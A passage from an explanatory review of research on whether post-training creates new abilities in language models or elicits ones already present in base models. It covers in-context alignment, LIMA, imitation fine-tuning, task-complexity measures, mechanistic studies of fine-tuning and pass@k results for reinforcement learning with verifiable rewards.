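In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the test with more models and on a standard benchmark, MT-Bench. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades a model's reply to a request and then its reply to a follow-up, each out of 10. OpenAI gave them access to the base version of GPT-4.

| Model | First reply: URIAL | First reply: tuned | Second reply: URIAL | Second reply: tuned |
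|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The tuned version did better than the base model prompted with URIAL in most cases, and the gap was often wider for newer models. Developers may have become better at post-training, since the base models' scores with URIAL hardly improved between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4. For GPT-4, the tuned version scored one point higher than the prompted base model on the first reply and four points higher on the second.

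Much of the gap on second replies came from the prompt. URIAL's examples all stop after one reply, so they don't show how to handle a follow-up. When Zhao and colleagues added three two-turn conversations to the prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, its second-reply score rose from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, compared with 7.73 for the tuned version. They did not report the same fix for GPT-4.

First replies improved with the first 10 to 30 good examples and then levelled off, even when the model had room for more than 200. Choosing the examples carefully worked better than adding more. Zhao and colleagues tested 100 candidates and kept those that raised the MT-Bench score most. This brought Llama 3.1 8B from 6.95 with URIAL to 7.81 on first replies, about two thirds of the way to the tuned model's 8.27. On AlpacaEval 2, which was not used to choose the examples, the same prompt raised the model's win rate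 by only about one percentage point.

Some of the base model's apparent instruction following depended on the sampling settings. When Zhao and colleagues always took the most likely token and penalised repetition, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first replies with no examples, against 7.00 with URIAL. With more random sampling, the base model did much worse, while the tuned version's score hardly changed. Tuning had made good answers likely enough to appear even under those settings, which is a gain in reliability even if the base model could already write them.

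With 3 to 30 examples, Llama 3.1 8B gave better first replies when the examples were in its prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them. Fine-tuning caught up only with 2,000 to 4,000 examples. But the fine-tuned models handled follow-ups better, even though none of their training examples contained one. A prompt made up of single replies led the base model to keep answering in the same pattern, while the effects of fine-tuning carried over to longer conversations.

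### Two tokens at the start of an answer

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, October 2026) fixed only the first two tokens of a base model's answer and let the model write the rest. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, starting Olmo 3 7B's answers with a full stop and a blank line, followed by "Okay", raised the share of correct first attempts from 42% to 78%. A version of Olmo trained with reinforcement learning on automatically checked problems scored 75%. For Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, starting with "Alright," raised the score from 72% to 87%.

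To find these openings, Wang and colleagues took the 20 that the model was most likely to write. They tried each on 30 training problems, sampled 16 answers per problem, and kept the opening whose answers agreed most often. The search used 9,600 sampled answers but no answer key, and choosing one opening out of 20 conveys less than five bits of information. They used the chosen opening for every problem and benchmark.

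The experiments also covered three more sets of mathematics problems and the HumanEval programming problems. On Olmo, the cue raised scores on all five problem sets by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9, often to the trained version's level or above. On Qwen, it raised the four mathematics scores to the trained version's level but made little difference to programming. On Llama 3.1 8B, none of the openings tested worked.

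Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning had made the same openings more common. Olmo's probability of starting with its cue rose from 14% to 65%, and Qwen's from 4% to 58%. When the base version of Olmo continued from an opening that the trained version had written, it matched the trained version's accuracy. So, at least for Olmo, training mostly changed how the model began its answers.

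The result also complicates Lin and colleagues' count, because it shows that changing a few stylistic words can have a large effect on what a model gets right. They would class "Okay" as a style token, yet it nearly doubled the number of correct answers on Olmo. Longer answers don't explain the gain, since some openings led to answers about twice as long but scored lower than no cue at all.

These results come from reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, on problems that a program can check. Wang and colleagues caution that post-training with several stages may add abilities that no opening would bring out. Their training also didn't use human preferences, so the experiment is indirect evidence about RLHF.

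### What the prompt supplies

A prompt may supply a skill that the model lacks. URIAL is open to this objection because Lin and colleagues modelled the example answers in its prompt on those of ChatGPT and GPT-4. OpenAI had trained both with RLHF, so the prompt passed on some of what human labellers had taught them. A researcher with only GPT-3 in 2021 would have had no such answers to copy.

URIAL mainly conveyed a style of answering. Zhao and colleagues tested this by altering its three examples. Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.25 on first replies without examples and 6.95 with them. It still scored 6.83 when given only the example answers, without their questions. Answers alone can't show a model how to get from a question to its answer, so they must have helped mostly by showing what a good answer looks like. When Zhao and colleagues attached each answer to the wrong question, the score fell to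 5.69, so the match between questions and answers also affected the model's replies.

Kojima and colleagues' phrase, "Let's think step by step," contains no arithmetic, and it barely helped small models. GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters went from 1.5% to 2.3% on MultiArith. If the phrase supplied the skill, the small model should have gained it too. Not every added phrase helped, either. With "Abrakadabra!" text-davinci-002 scored 15.5%, slightly below its score with no added text.

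The objection is stronger against worked examples. GPT-3 scored 19.0% with the phrase alone and 44.3% with worked examples, but the examples had to resemble the task. On MultiArith, text-davinci-002 scored 88.2% with arithmetic examples and 27.0% with examples of common-sense questions. Part of that difference comes from the format of the answers, but the arithmetic examples also show how to break a problem down. So 19.0% is the safer estimate of the arithmetic GPT-3 could do when merely told to reason, while 44.3% is an estimate of what it could do once shown a method.

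### Doing without a prompt

Even if a good prompt exists, most users can't write it, a point that came up in a LessWrong exchange soon after ChatGPT appeared. Jozdien thought it made no qualitative difference that InstructGPT didn't need a question-and-answer format around the request. rpglover64 (2023), in *What's actually going on in the "mind" of the model*, disagreed, and Jozdien conceded, explaining that he had meant the range of text the model could imitate, not its usefulness to people. Jozdien had also noticed that GPT-3 began to repeat itself and invent further questions after a few lines, which fine-tuning corrected.

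A developer can answer part of this objection by writing the prompt once and adding it to every request, hidden from users. Lin and colleagues note that the computation for a fixed prompt can be stored and reused, and context distillation removes the need for the prompt altogether. Users then need no skill to operate the assistant, and the developer can build it without collecting human comparisons.

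A developer's prompt has to work for whatever users type next, and the experiments favour tuning for this. The tuned models in Zhao and colleagues' tests handled follow-ups and different sampling settings better. Much of this improvement counts as elicitation if we judge the base model by what an expert can get from it with one prompt and a well-chosen sampling method, but if we judge it by an ordinary user's first attempt, tuning gave the user something new.

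### What recent base models have read

A base model from 2024 or later may behave like an assistant because its pretraining text contains conversations with assistants. If so, its response to a prompt is poor evidence of what earlier base models such as GPT-3 could do. *Task Contamination* (2023) describes a related problem with benchmarks, where a model that saw examples of a task during pretraining gives a false impression of how well it can do the task from a prompt alone. The newer model's ability to act as an assistant is still real, and the model had it before post-training.

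Developers have also deliberately added assistant-style text to pretraining data. *Instruction Pre-Training* (2024) describes adding synthetic instruction-response pairs to the raw text. Olmo 3's developers similarly added instructions and worked reasoning, and Wang and colleagues could trace the effect because the developers had released the data. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in the last part of Olmo 3's pretraining.

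To test whether "okay" worked because of the training data, the researchers replaced it with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that data and trained the model again. Before the change, starting an answer with "Chicken" led the model to invent a problem about chicken nuggets, and it scored 2.4% on MATH-500. Afterwards, it scored 37.2% with the same opening, about as well as with "Okay". In another run, they replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose", and the model's score with the instruction "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6% to 17%. The two-token result is therefore strong evidence that reinforcement learning elicited reasoning already present in Olmo. But much of that reasoning was there because developers had trained Olmo on examples written by another model, which would have counted as post-training in 2022.

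The older experiments avoid this problem. GPT-3's training data ends in October 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so chatbot transcripts can't explain the scores of 19.0% and 44.3% on MultiArith. Askell and colleagues also published before ChatGPT. Their models were trained on web pages, books, questions and answers from Stack Exchange, technical chat logs and film scripts, and could play a helpful assistant once a prompt had introduced the character. This is the best evidence that a model doesn't need transcripts of other assistants to play the role.

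Models trained only on old text allow a more extreme test. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 requests and responses, building each response from the words of a passage written before 1913 and a short list of common function words. The resulting model was comparable to other historical models whose developers had used modern AI systems to teach them to follow instructions. However, its pretraining text included court testimony, parliamentary debates and dialogues, so the model had already been trained on many examples of people answering questions.

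This evidence comes from light fine-tuning rather than prompting, and it has some modern influence because Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote the requests. Such influence is difficult to keep out. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie, a larger model trained on text from before 1931, could name the US president of 1936. A closer test of what GPT-3 had from pretraining would be to give a historical base model a fixed prompt of period dialogues, with no fine-tuning, and see whether it does as well as its tuned version.

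## How small a change to the model is enough

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment (supervised fine-tuning and RLHF) teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. A base model can imitate forum posts, adverts and exam papers, and on this hypothesis alignment mostly gets it to write like a helpful assistant instead. If so, they reasoned, a rather small set of examples should be enough to align it.

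### A thousand examples

To test this, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 pairs of requests and answers, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the pairs from Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, and 50 from a public collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves. The requests varied widely, but the answers were all in the style of a helpful assistant.

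Crowdworkers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with commercial assistants on 300 new requests. DaVinci003 is OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had been through RLHF.

| Compared with | LIMA's answer equal or better |
|---|---|
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 65% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% |

These figures count ties in LIMA's favour, so LIMA won outright less often than they suggest.

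Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned the same LLaMA model on the 52,000 examples of Alpaca, a public data set, and crowdworkers tended to prefer LIMA's answers. In tests on a smaller LLaMA, training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the grades ChatGPT gave the model's answers. Filtering the examples for quality raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale.

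None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained a follow-up question, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in live conversations. Zhou and colleagues added 30 sample dialogues and trained again from the base model. The new version failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues are too few to teach a model how conversations work, so the model must have learned most of this in pretraining.

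LIMA's win over DaVinci003 is weaker evidence about RLHF because the two models had different base models. LIMA may have won because LLaMA was a better starting point or because the fine-tuning examples were better. Zhou and colleagues did not apply RLHF to LLaMA, which would have been the direct comparison. Dubois and colleagues kept the base model fixed and found that PPO improved on supervised fine-tuning.

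The test also did little to measure difficult skills. Zhou and colleagues wrote 230 of the requests and took 70 from Reddit, and people judged the answers by which they preferred. We can learn little about whether a model can solve a hard equation from how it answers a request for a recipe or for advice on a shy child. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that LIMA is less robust than a commercial product, because an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can often lead to a weak answer.

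LIMA's training set was larger than it sounds. It had fewer examples than InstructGPT's supervised stage, but they were much longer. Going by the average lengths in the paper, LIMA's answers came to about 685,000 tokens, more than half of them from wikiHow. The demonstrations that OpenAI's contractors wrote for InstructGPT came to roughly 550,000 tokens.

### Copying a stronger model's answers

Crowdworkers can give high ratings to a model that has learned little besides style. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned GPT-2 and two LLaMA models on ChatGPT's answers, using up to 150 million tokens. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. Yet training on this broad mix of conversations did not improve scores on tests of knowledge and programming, and it lowered some.

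The imitation models learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the base model also used a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list 83% of the time. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model both explained the difference between two reinforcement learning algorithms with an opening paragraph, a list and a summary, but the imitation model's explanation was completely wrong, while ChatGPT's was mostly right.

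Gudibande and colleagues also tried a narrower kind of imitation. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers similar to those in Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. They then trained LLaMA on those alone.

| Training | LLaMA 7B on Natural Questions | LLaMA 13B on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
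| ChatGPT's answers to similar questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The narrow training closed about a third of the gap for the smaller model and nearly two thirds for the larger one. Some of the improvement may be new knowledge, but 6,000 short answers can cover only a small part of Wikipedia. Much of the gain probably came from practice at recalling a fact and stating it briefly.

This gives the elicitation view some support. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of a model's capabilities and that fine-tuning trains it to extract what it knows. They found that a larger base model helped far more than extra imitation data. They also warn against fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know, because it may learn to guess confidently instead of reporting what it knows.

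But the experiment can't show where ChatGPT's advantage came from. OpenAI had not released ChatGPT's base model, so the gap might be due to better pretraining, RLHF or both. Gudibande and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning to train their models to imitate ChatGPT's answers, and they note that RLHF might have done better. Their results are consistent with *LIMA*'s conclusion about where knowledge comes from. But *LIMA* relies mainly on crowdworkers' preferences, and the results show that crowdworkers can prefer a model that has become worse at recalling facts.

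### More examples, higher scores

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis on tasks with right and wrong answers. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on growing numbers of examples for mathematics, programming, following precise instructions, and questions that take several steps to answer. Scores rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

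score ∝ D^(1/b)

Under this law, every tenfold increase in examples multiplies the score by the same factor, 10^(1/b). If b were 5, the factor would be about 1.6, and a model that scored 20% after 100 examples would score about 32% after 1,000 and 50% after 10,000. The gains per example shrink, but there is no point at which a few examples have done all the work. (The law must fail eventually, since no score can exceed 100%.)

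They then used GPT-4o to classify the errors in the wrong answers. Formatting errors largely disappeared after about 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts. Reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the number of examples grew, and this decline accounted for most of the later improvement.

One of their comparisons shows how badly preferences can mislead. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems. On GSM8K's test questions, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%, so the mathematics copy must have been right where the LIMA copy was wrong on at least 31.8% of the questions. Yet GPT-4o, asked to choose the better response using the same prompt as *LIMA*, preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time. Even if the other 15.6% all fell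 among the questions that only the mathematics copy got right, GPT-4o still preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 16% of the test.

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the superficial alignment hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. They are right to reject its corollary that a small set of examples is enough, since it was not enough for mathematics. It is less clear that the later examples added an ability, because the models may already have been able to solve many of the additional problems, only less reliably. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish a new ability from a more reliable one. But GSM8K's solutions show how to break a problem into smaller questions, so they may also have taught the models a method.

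They also tested knowledge directly, with questions about 100 news events from after the end of Llama 3 8B's training data. The base model answered 8 of the 100 simple questions correctly. A copy trained to reason in steps answered 32, although its training examples didn't mention the events, so it must have guessed better or made better use of what it knew. When the researchers supplied the new facts, models with this training also learned and applied them better than the base model did. Post-training can therefore add knowledge. This rules out a version of the hypothesis in which all knowledge comes from pretraining, but Zhou and colleagues had said only that knowledge comes "almost entirely" from it.

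Lambert has tried to keep the central idea without the word "superficial". His newsletter essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (Interconnects, 2025) describes post-training as extracting and amplifying valuable behaviours in the base model. He thinks *LIMA* got some important intuitions right for the wrong reasons. He argues that a few thousand examples can change a model a great deal and raise its scores on chat benchmarks, but that this often doesn't carry over to harder tasks. He also doesn't think the changes that help on harder tasks are a matter of style. A base model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can learn to write out long chains of reasoning, and then does better on a wide range of other reasoning tests.

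Lambert's main evidence is how few problems reinforcement learning needs. Developers once tried to teach mathematics with huge supervised data sets, and one of these, OpenMathInstruct 2, improved results with up to 14.3 million examples. Lambert points out that most of that gain came early in training, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can far surpass it. He infers that if so few problems are enough, training must mostly be reinforcing behaviours the model already had.

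However, the number of problems is a poor measure of how much a model could learn from them, because reinforcement learning allows many attempts at each one. Lambert also admits that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and suggests that it is often safer to assume the skill appeared in the pretraining data. That may be useful advice for developers, but it makes the theory hard to refute. He has since limited the theory to light post-training.

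### The length of the shortest program

The two sides of this dispute measured different things. Zhou and colleagues counted examples, Lin and colleagues used a prompt, and other researchers counted how many weights they had to change. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) puts all of these on one scale, the number of bits it takes to adapt a model to a task.

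They define a task as a set of possible inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring the outputs. For school mathematics, the inputs are word problems and the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The complexity of a task T at a target score δ is then the length of the shortest program that reaches the target:

C(T, δ) = the smallest length of a program P whose average score on T is at least δ

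A program that solved 90% of word problems from scratch would probably be very long, since it would have to handle both English and arithmetic. If the program may also use the weights θ of a pretrained model, it can be much shorter. Its minimum length is written C(T, δ | θ), and the difference

C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ)

is the information that the model contains about the task.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the superficial alignment hypothesis as the claim that many useful tasks are complex without a pretrained model but need only a short program with one. They don't set a maximum program length or a minimum score because they see no principled way to choose either, so they measure the best score they can reach at each length.

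No general method can find the shortest program for a task, but the length of any working program is an upper limit on the shortest possible length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote their programs in Python and didn't count the standard software libraries toward the length. Some programs put a prompt in front of each question, some fine-tune the model on a stored set of examples, and some add a small set of extra weights.

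The researchers measure the size of stored text after compressing it with the model itself, so a text to which the model gives probability p takes up −log₂ p bits. A worked solution of 200 tokens takes 200 bits if each token has a probability of one half, and about 2,000 bits if each has a probability of one in a thousand. Examples in a familiar style therefore add much less to a program's length than surprising content does. This is a better measure than counting examples, and it works on the same principle as the one Donoway and colleagues proposed.

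With a minimal prompt, the three base models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of only 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. In programs that use a prompt, the Python script takes up 3,704 bits. If this program was one of them, as its length suggests, its compressed prompt took up only about 650 bits, or 82 bytes.

A 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU. A 151-kilobyte program raised Olmo3-32B's score on GSM8K to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. The rankings used to train InstructGPT's reward model could hold far more than 4,000 bits of information, so they could have specified a substantial change in behaviour.

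These base models are also cleaner than the ones in many prompting experiments. Vergara-Browne and colleagues got most of their results from models at the end of the first stage of pretraining. For Olmo 3, this was before the developers added to the training data the instructions and worked reasoning that made "Okay" such an effective opening.

The framework is consistent with Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that more examples bring better results, because a higher target score may need a longer program. The two sides can then both be right, since the base model needs only a short program to reach a good score but a longer one to reach an excellent score.

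Vergara-Browne and colleagues also measured how post-training changes the length of program needed to reach a given score. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the base model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits improved the score little. A user could now use a short prompt to get what had previously required fine-tuning, which is close to a definition of elicitation.

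But post-training raised the best score as well. Before post-training, SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, reached at most 58.4% on GSM8K, even with a program of about 6 gigabytes, large enough to replace every weight in the model. After post-training, it reached 82.8%. On IFEval, the test of following precise instructions, its best score rose from 49.6% to 70.5%. If the budget allows every program the researchers tried, this counts as creating capability.

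There are two reasons to be cautious about that. The post-training data for both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues note, so the models had been trained for these tests. The comparison also seems to cover more than post-training, because the paper counts only the first stage as pretraining, and SmolLM3's developers trained it on a further 3.2 trillion tokens between that stage and post-training. Some of the rise from 58.4% to 82.8% may come from that extra training.

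A short program is also weaker evidence of existing ability than it looks, because the definition doesn't limit how long the program may run. A short self-play program like AlphaGo Zero's can master Go if it runs for long enough, so by this measure Go is a simple task even without a pretrained model, and the hypothesis doesn't cover it. For school mathematics, the hypothesis assumes that no short program could perform well without the model. That is very plausible, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge they can't measure it. They also count only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it.

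### Changes inside the network

A program's length measures how much information an adaptation needs, not how the adaptation changes the network. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied those changes in models small enough to inspect closely. They pretrained a transformer to count letters, mostly a's, in artificial strings, and then fine-tuned it to count b's. In some of the fine-tuning data, each string had one more b than a's, so the model could get the right answer by counting a's and adding one.

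If the model had seldom counted b's in pretraining, it used the shortcut and failed on strings where the rule didn't hold. Removing 5 to 15 neurons was enough to restore its original ability to count a's. Jain and colleagues call the added part a "wrapper", a small amount of new processing around an old capability.

They found something similar in small language models that wrote children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Within 30 steps, between 44% and 88% of the stories contained a twist, depending on how the researchers had tried to remove twists. A model that had never seen twists in pretraining reached 31% in the same number of steps.

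But fine-tuning sometimes changed the old computation. With larger updates and no shortcut in the data, the model changed which letters it attended to. In some runs it also learned to count b properly, which it had not done well before. Fine-tuning therefore tends to produce a thin wrapper when updates are small and an existing ability nearly fits the task. Instruction tuning of a large base model often meets those conditions, though not necessarily for every skill.

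Preference training can also suppress a behaviour without removing the model's capacity for it. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) less toxic. They first found neurons that push the model towards insults and swear words. DPO cut the average toxicity score from 0.45 to 0.21 but left these neurons' output weights almost unchanged. Many small changes elsewhere in the model made the neurons less active, and reactivating them made the model toxic again.

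Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that this explanation covers only a small part of the effect. They tested GPT-2 medium and three newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B. In each base model, they set the toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity levels and changed nothing else. This accounted for 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity. The rest came from slight shifts across all the neurons of the same type. About half pushed towards toxicity and half away from it, with a small net reduction.

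Yang and colleagues then edited the activity of the base models' neurons directly, without changing any weights or using preference pairs. With suitable settings, this reduced toxicity more than DPO did in all four models, though they did somewhat worse on a measure of how well they continued Wikipedia sentences. So the base models could already write less toxic text, and a fairly simple adjustment was enough to make them do it. This is good evidence for elicitation, but only of a change in how the models write. Neither study tested whether preference training can make a model solve a problem that it couldn't solve before.

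Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, examined a case where fine-tuning did improve a skill. They told LLaMA 7B and three fine-tuned versions of it which object was in each of seven boxes, then asked what one box contained. The base model was right 66% of the time. Vicuna, fine-tuned on conversations with ChatGPT, got 67%. The two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic got 82%.

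Prakash and colleagues traced the skill in the base model to 72 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. These heads find where the right box appears in the text and retrieve the object from there. All three fine-tuned models used the same heads for the same purpose. When the researchers copied the heads' activity from an arithmetic model into the base model, the base model improved.

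With all but the original 72 attention heads disabled, the arithmetic models scored 73% and 72%, compared with 66% for the base model. By a rough calculation, strengthening the old mechanism accounts for about two fifths of the improvement. The rest depended on additional heads, and the full mechanism in the arithmetic models had 175. Prakash and colleagues emphasise that fine-tuning enhanced the existing mechanism, but it also brought in components that the base model had not needed for the task.

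These studies used small models or narrow fine-tuning. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with versions after supervised fine-tuning or full post-training. To find where a model stores a fact, they gave it a false statement, such as one placing Seattle in France, and replaced its internal activity at one point with its activity on a true statement about Paris. If the model then judged the false statement true, that point helped store the fact.

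The important points were almost the same before and after post-training, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher for Llama. This was true even of facts that appeared in the fine-tuning data. The models also distinguished true statements from false ones in much the same way, which agrees with Laubrock's results. They differed more in how they refused requests. Du and colleagues found a pattern of activity that caused refusals in both post-trained and base models, but the corresponding pattern from the base models had little effect on the post-trained ones.

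Du and colleagues also moved representations of facts between the base and post-trained versions of a model. Those from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained model, so post-training had kept them usable. Transfer often failed in the other direction, and the researchers conclude that post-training also developed new representations of knowledge, which the base model could not use.

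## When reinforcement learning goes beyond the base model

Since 2025, researchers have debated the same question mainly in relation to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers. This allows sharper tests, because a researcher can sample a thousand solutions to a math problem and count the correct ones, which isn't possible with stories.

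Results for RLVR don't automatically apply to RLHF. A reward model is reliable only for answers like those that people compared, whereas a checker accepts a right answer however unusual the solution, so developers can train for longer before the score becomes unreliable. They also tend to penalize the model less for moving away from its starting point. OpenAI used a KL penalty of 0.02 for InstructGPT, while several RLVR recipes have none. RLVR runs for reasoning models also use far more compute than RLHF. If training under these conditions doesn't take a model beyond its base, RLHF probably didn't either, but if it does, RLHF still may not have.

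### Better on one try, often worse on many

Much of the argument goes back to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared base models with RLVR-trained versions of the same models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The mathematics experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and the 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The training problems came from GSM8K and MATH, and only a correct final answer earned a reward.

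The trained models did better with one sample per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of samples, k, grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming and in mathematics problems with diagrams, although the starting models in those tests had already been instruction-tuned.

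They also ran a more controlled experiment, training Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and testing it on those problems and 821 others. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
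| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training nearly tripled the score on first attempts at new problems but lowered the score by about five points when the model had 256 attempts per problem (k = 256). Coverage fell even on the training problems.

The results are less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, and on the easier MATH500 test all six trained models scored 0.2 to 1.2 points above the base model at k = 256. The base model had already reached 96.2%, so there was little room for a gap in either direction.

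On harder problems, the trained model mostly solved a subset of what the base model could solve. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 at least once. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23. On about 50 consecutive programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model never solved.

Some of the loss comes from reduced variety. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, it did slightly better but still fell short of the base model. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 also helped a little. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, although one might expect the penalty to preserve the base model's range. It is therefore not safe to assume that RLHF's stronger penalty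 protects coverage.

Yue and colleagues go further and argue that the trained model's solutions were already in the base model's distribution. Their evidence is perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model, averaged over its tokens. On two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own most predictable solutions. But two problems are a very small sample, and an average can hide an unlikely step that the solution depends on. If one token in a 1,000-token solution has a probability of one in a million, it raises the solution's perplexity by only about 1.4%.

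Distillation, which here means fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, gave a different result. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did much better than the base model at every k. This fits the earlier point that supervised examples can contain behaviour the base model would rarely produce. But the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't produce new reasoning, because DeepSeek-R1 was itself trained with large-scale reinforcement learning and may have gained some of its methods that way.

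### Lucky guesses

The objection that extra samples reward guessing is serious at these values of k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right once in a thousand tries. The chance that 1,024 guesses include the right answer is

1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.64

On a set of 30 problems, a random guesser would therefore "solve" about 19, as many as the trained model did.

Language models don't choose numbers uniformly, so the real effect is probably smaller. But it is likely to favour the base model, which gives more varied answers. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that a base model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts at an AIME problem, while its trained version gave 8.0.

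Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read the reasoning themselves. On GSM8K, they looked at the problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The base model solved 25 of these, with at least one sound solution for 24. The trained model also solved 25, with at least one sound solution for 23. For AIME, they first removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, which left 18. The base model solved seven of the hardest, with sound reasoning on five and an ambiguous case on another. The trained model solved six, with sound reasoning on four. Lucky guesses clearly don't explain the GSM8K results, but the difference between five and four on AIME is too small to show which model could really solve more.

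One of the base-model solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct shows how hard such checks are. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own each of four items. The model sets up the right equation, but it adds the ownership figures to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later gets 805 instead of 905 for another sum. The two mistakes cancel, so the model still arrives at the right answer, 73.

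Programming results are stronger evidence against the objection, because a guess almost never passes a full set of tests. The base models also overtook the models trained with reinforcement learning on programming problems at large k.

Other researchers have since used metrics that count a sample only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) notes that studies scoring the reasoning give a more optimistic view of RLVR. To see why they might, suppose that 10% of a model's solutions are sound, that sound solutions reach the right answer 95% of the time, and that unsound ones do so 5% of the time. If the reward depends only on the answer, 14% of all solutions earn it, and 68% of those are sound, so training on that reward makes sound reasoning more common. But the model in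 this example could already reason soundly one time in ten, so training would only make it more reliable.

### When every attempt fails

Plain RLVR has difficulty with problems the model can't yet solve, because there is nothing to reward. Most of these studies use an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each problem and gives each answer an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

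Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the answers in a group are all wrong or all right, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. (A small constant in the denominator avoids dividing by zero.) The rewards for that problem then don't change the model.

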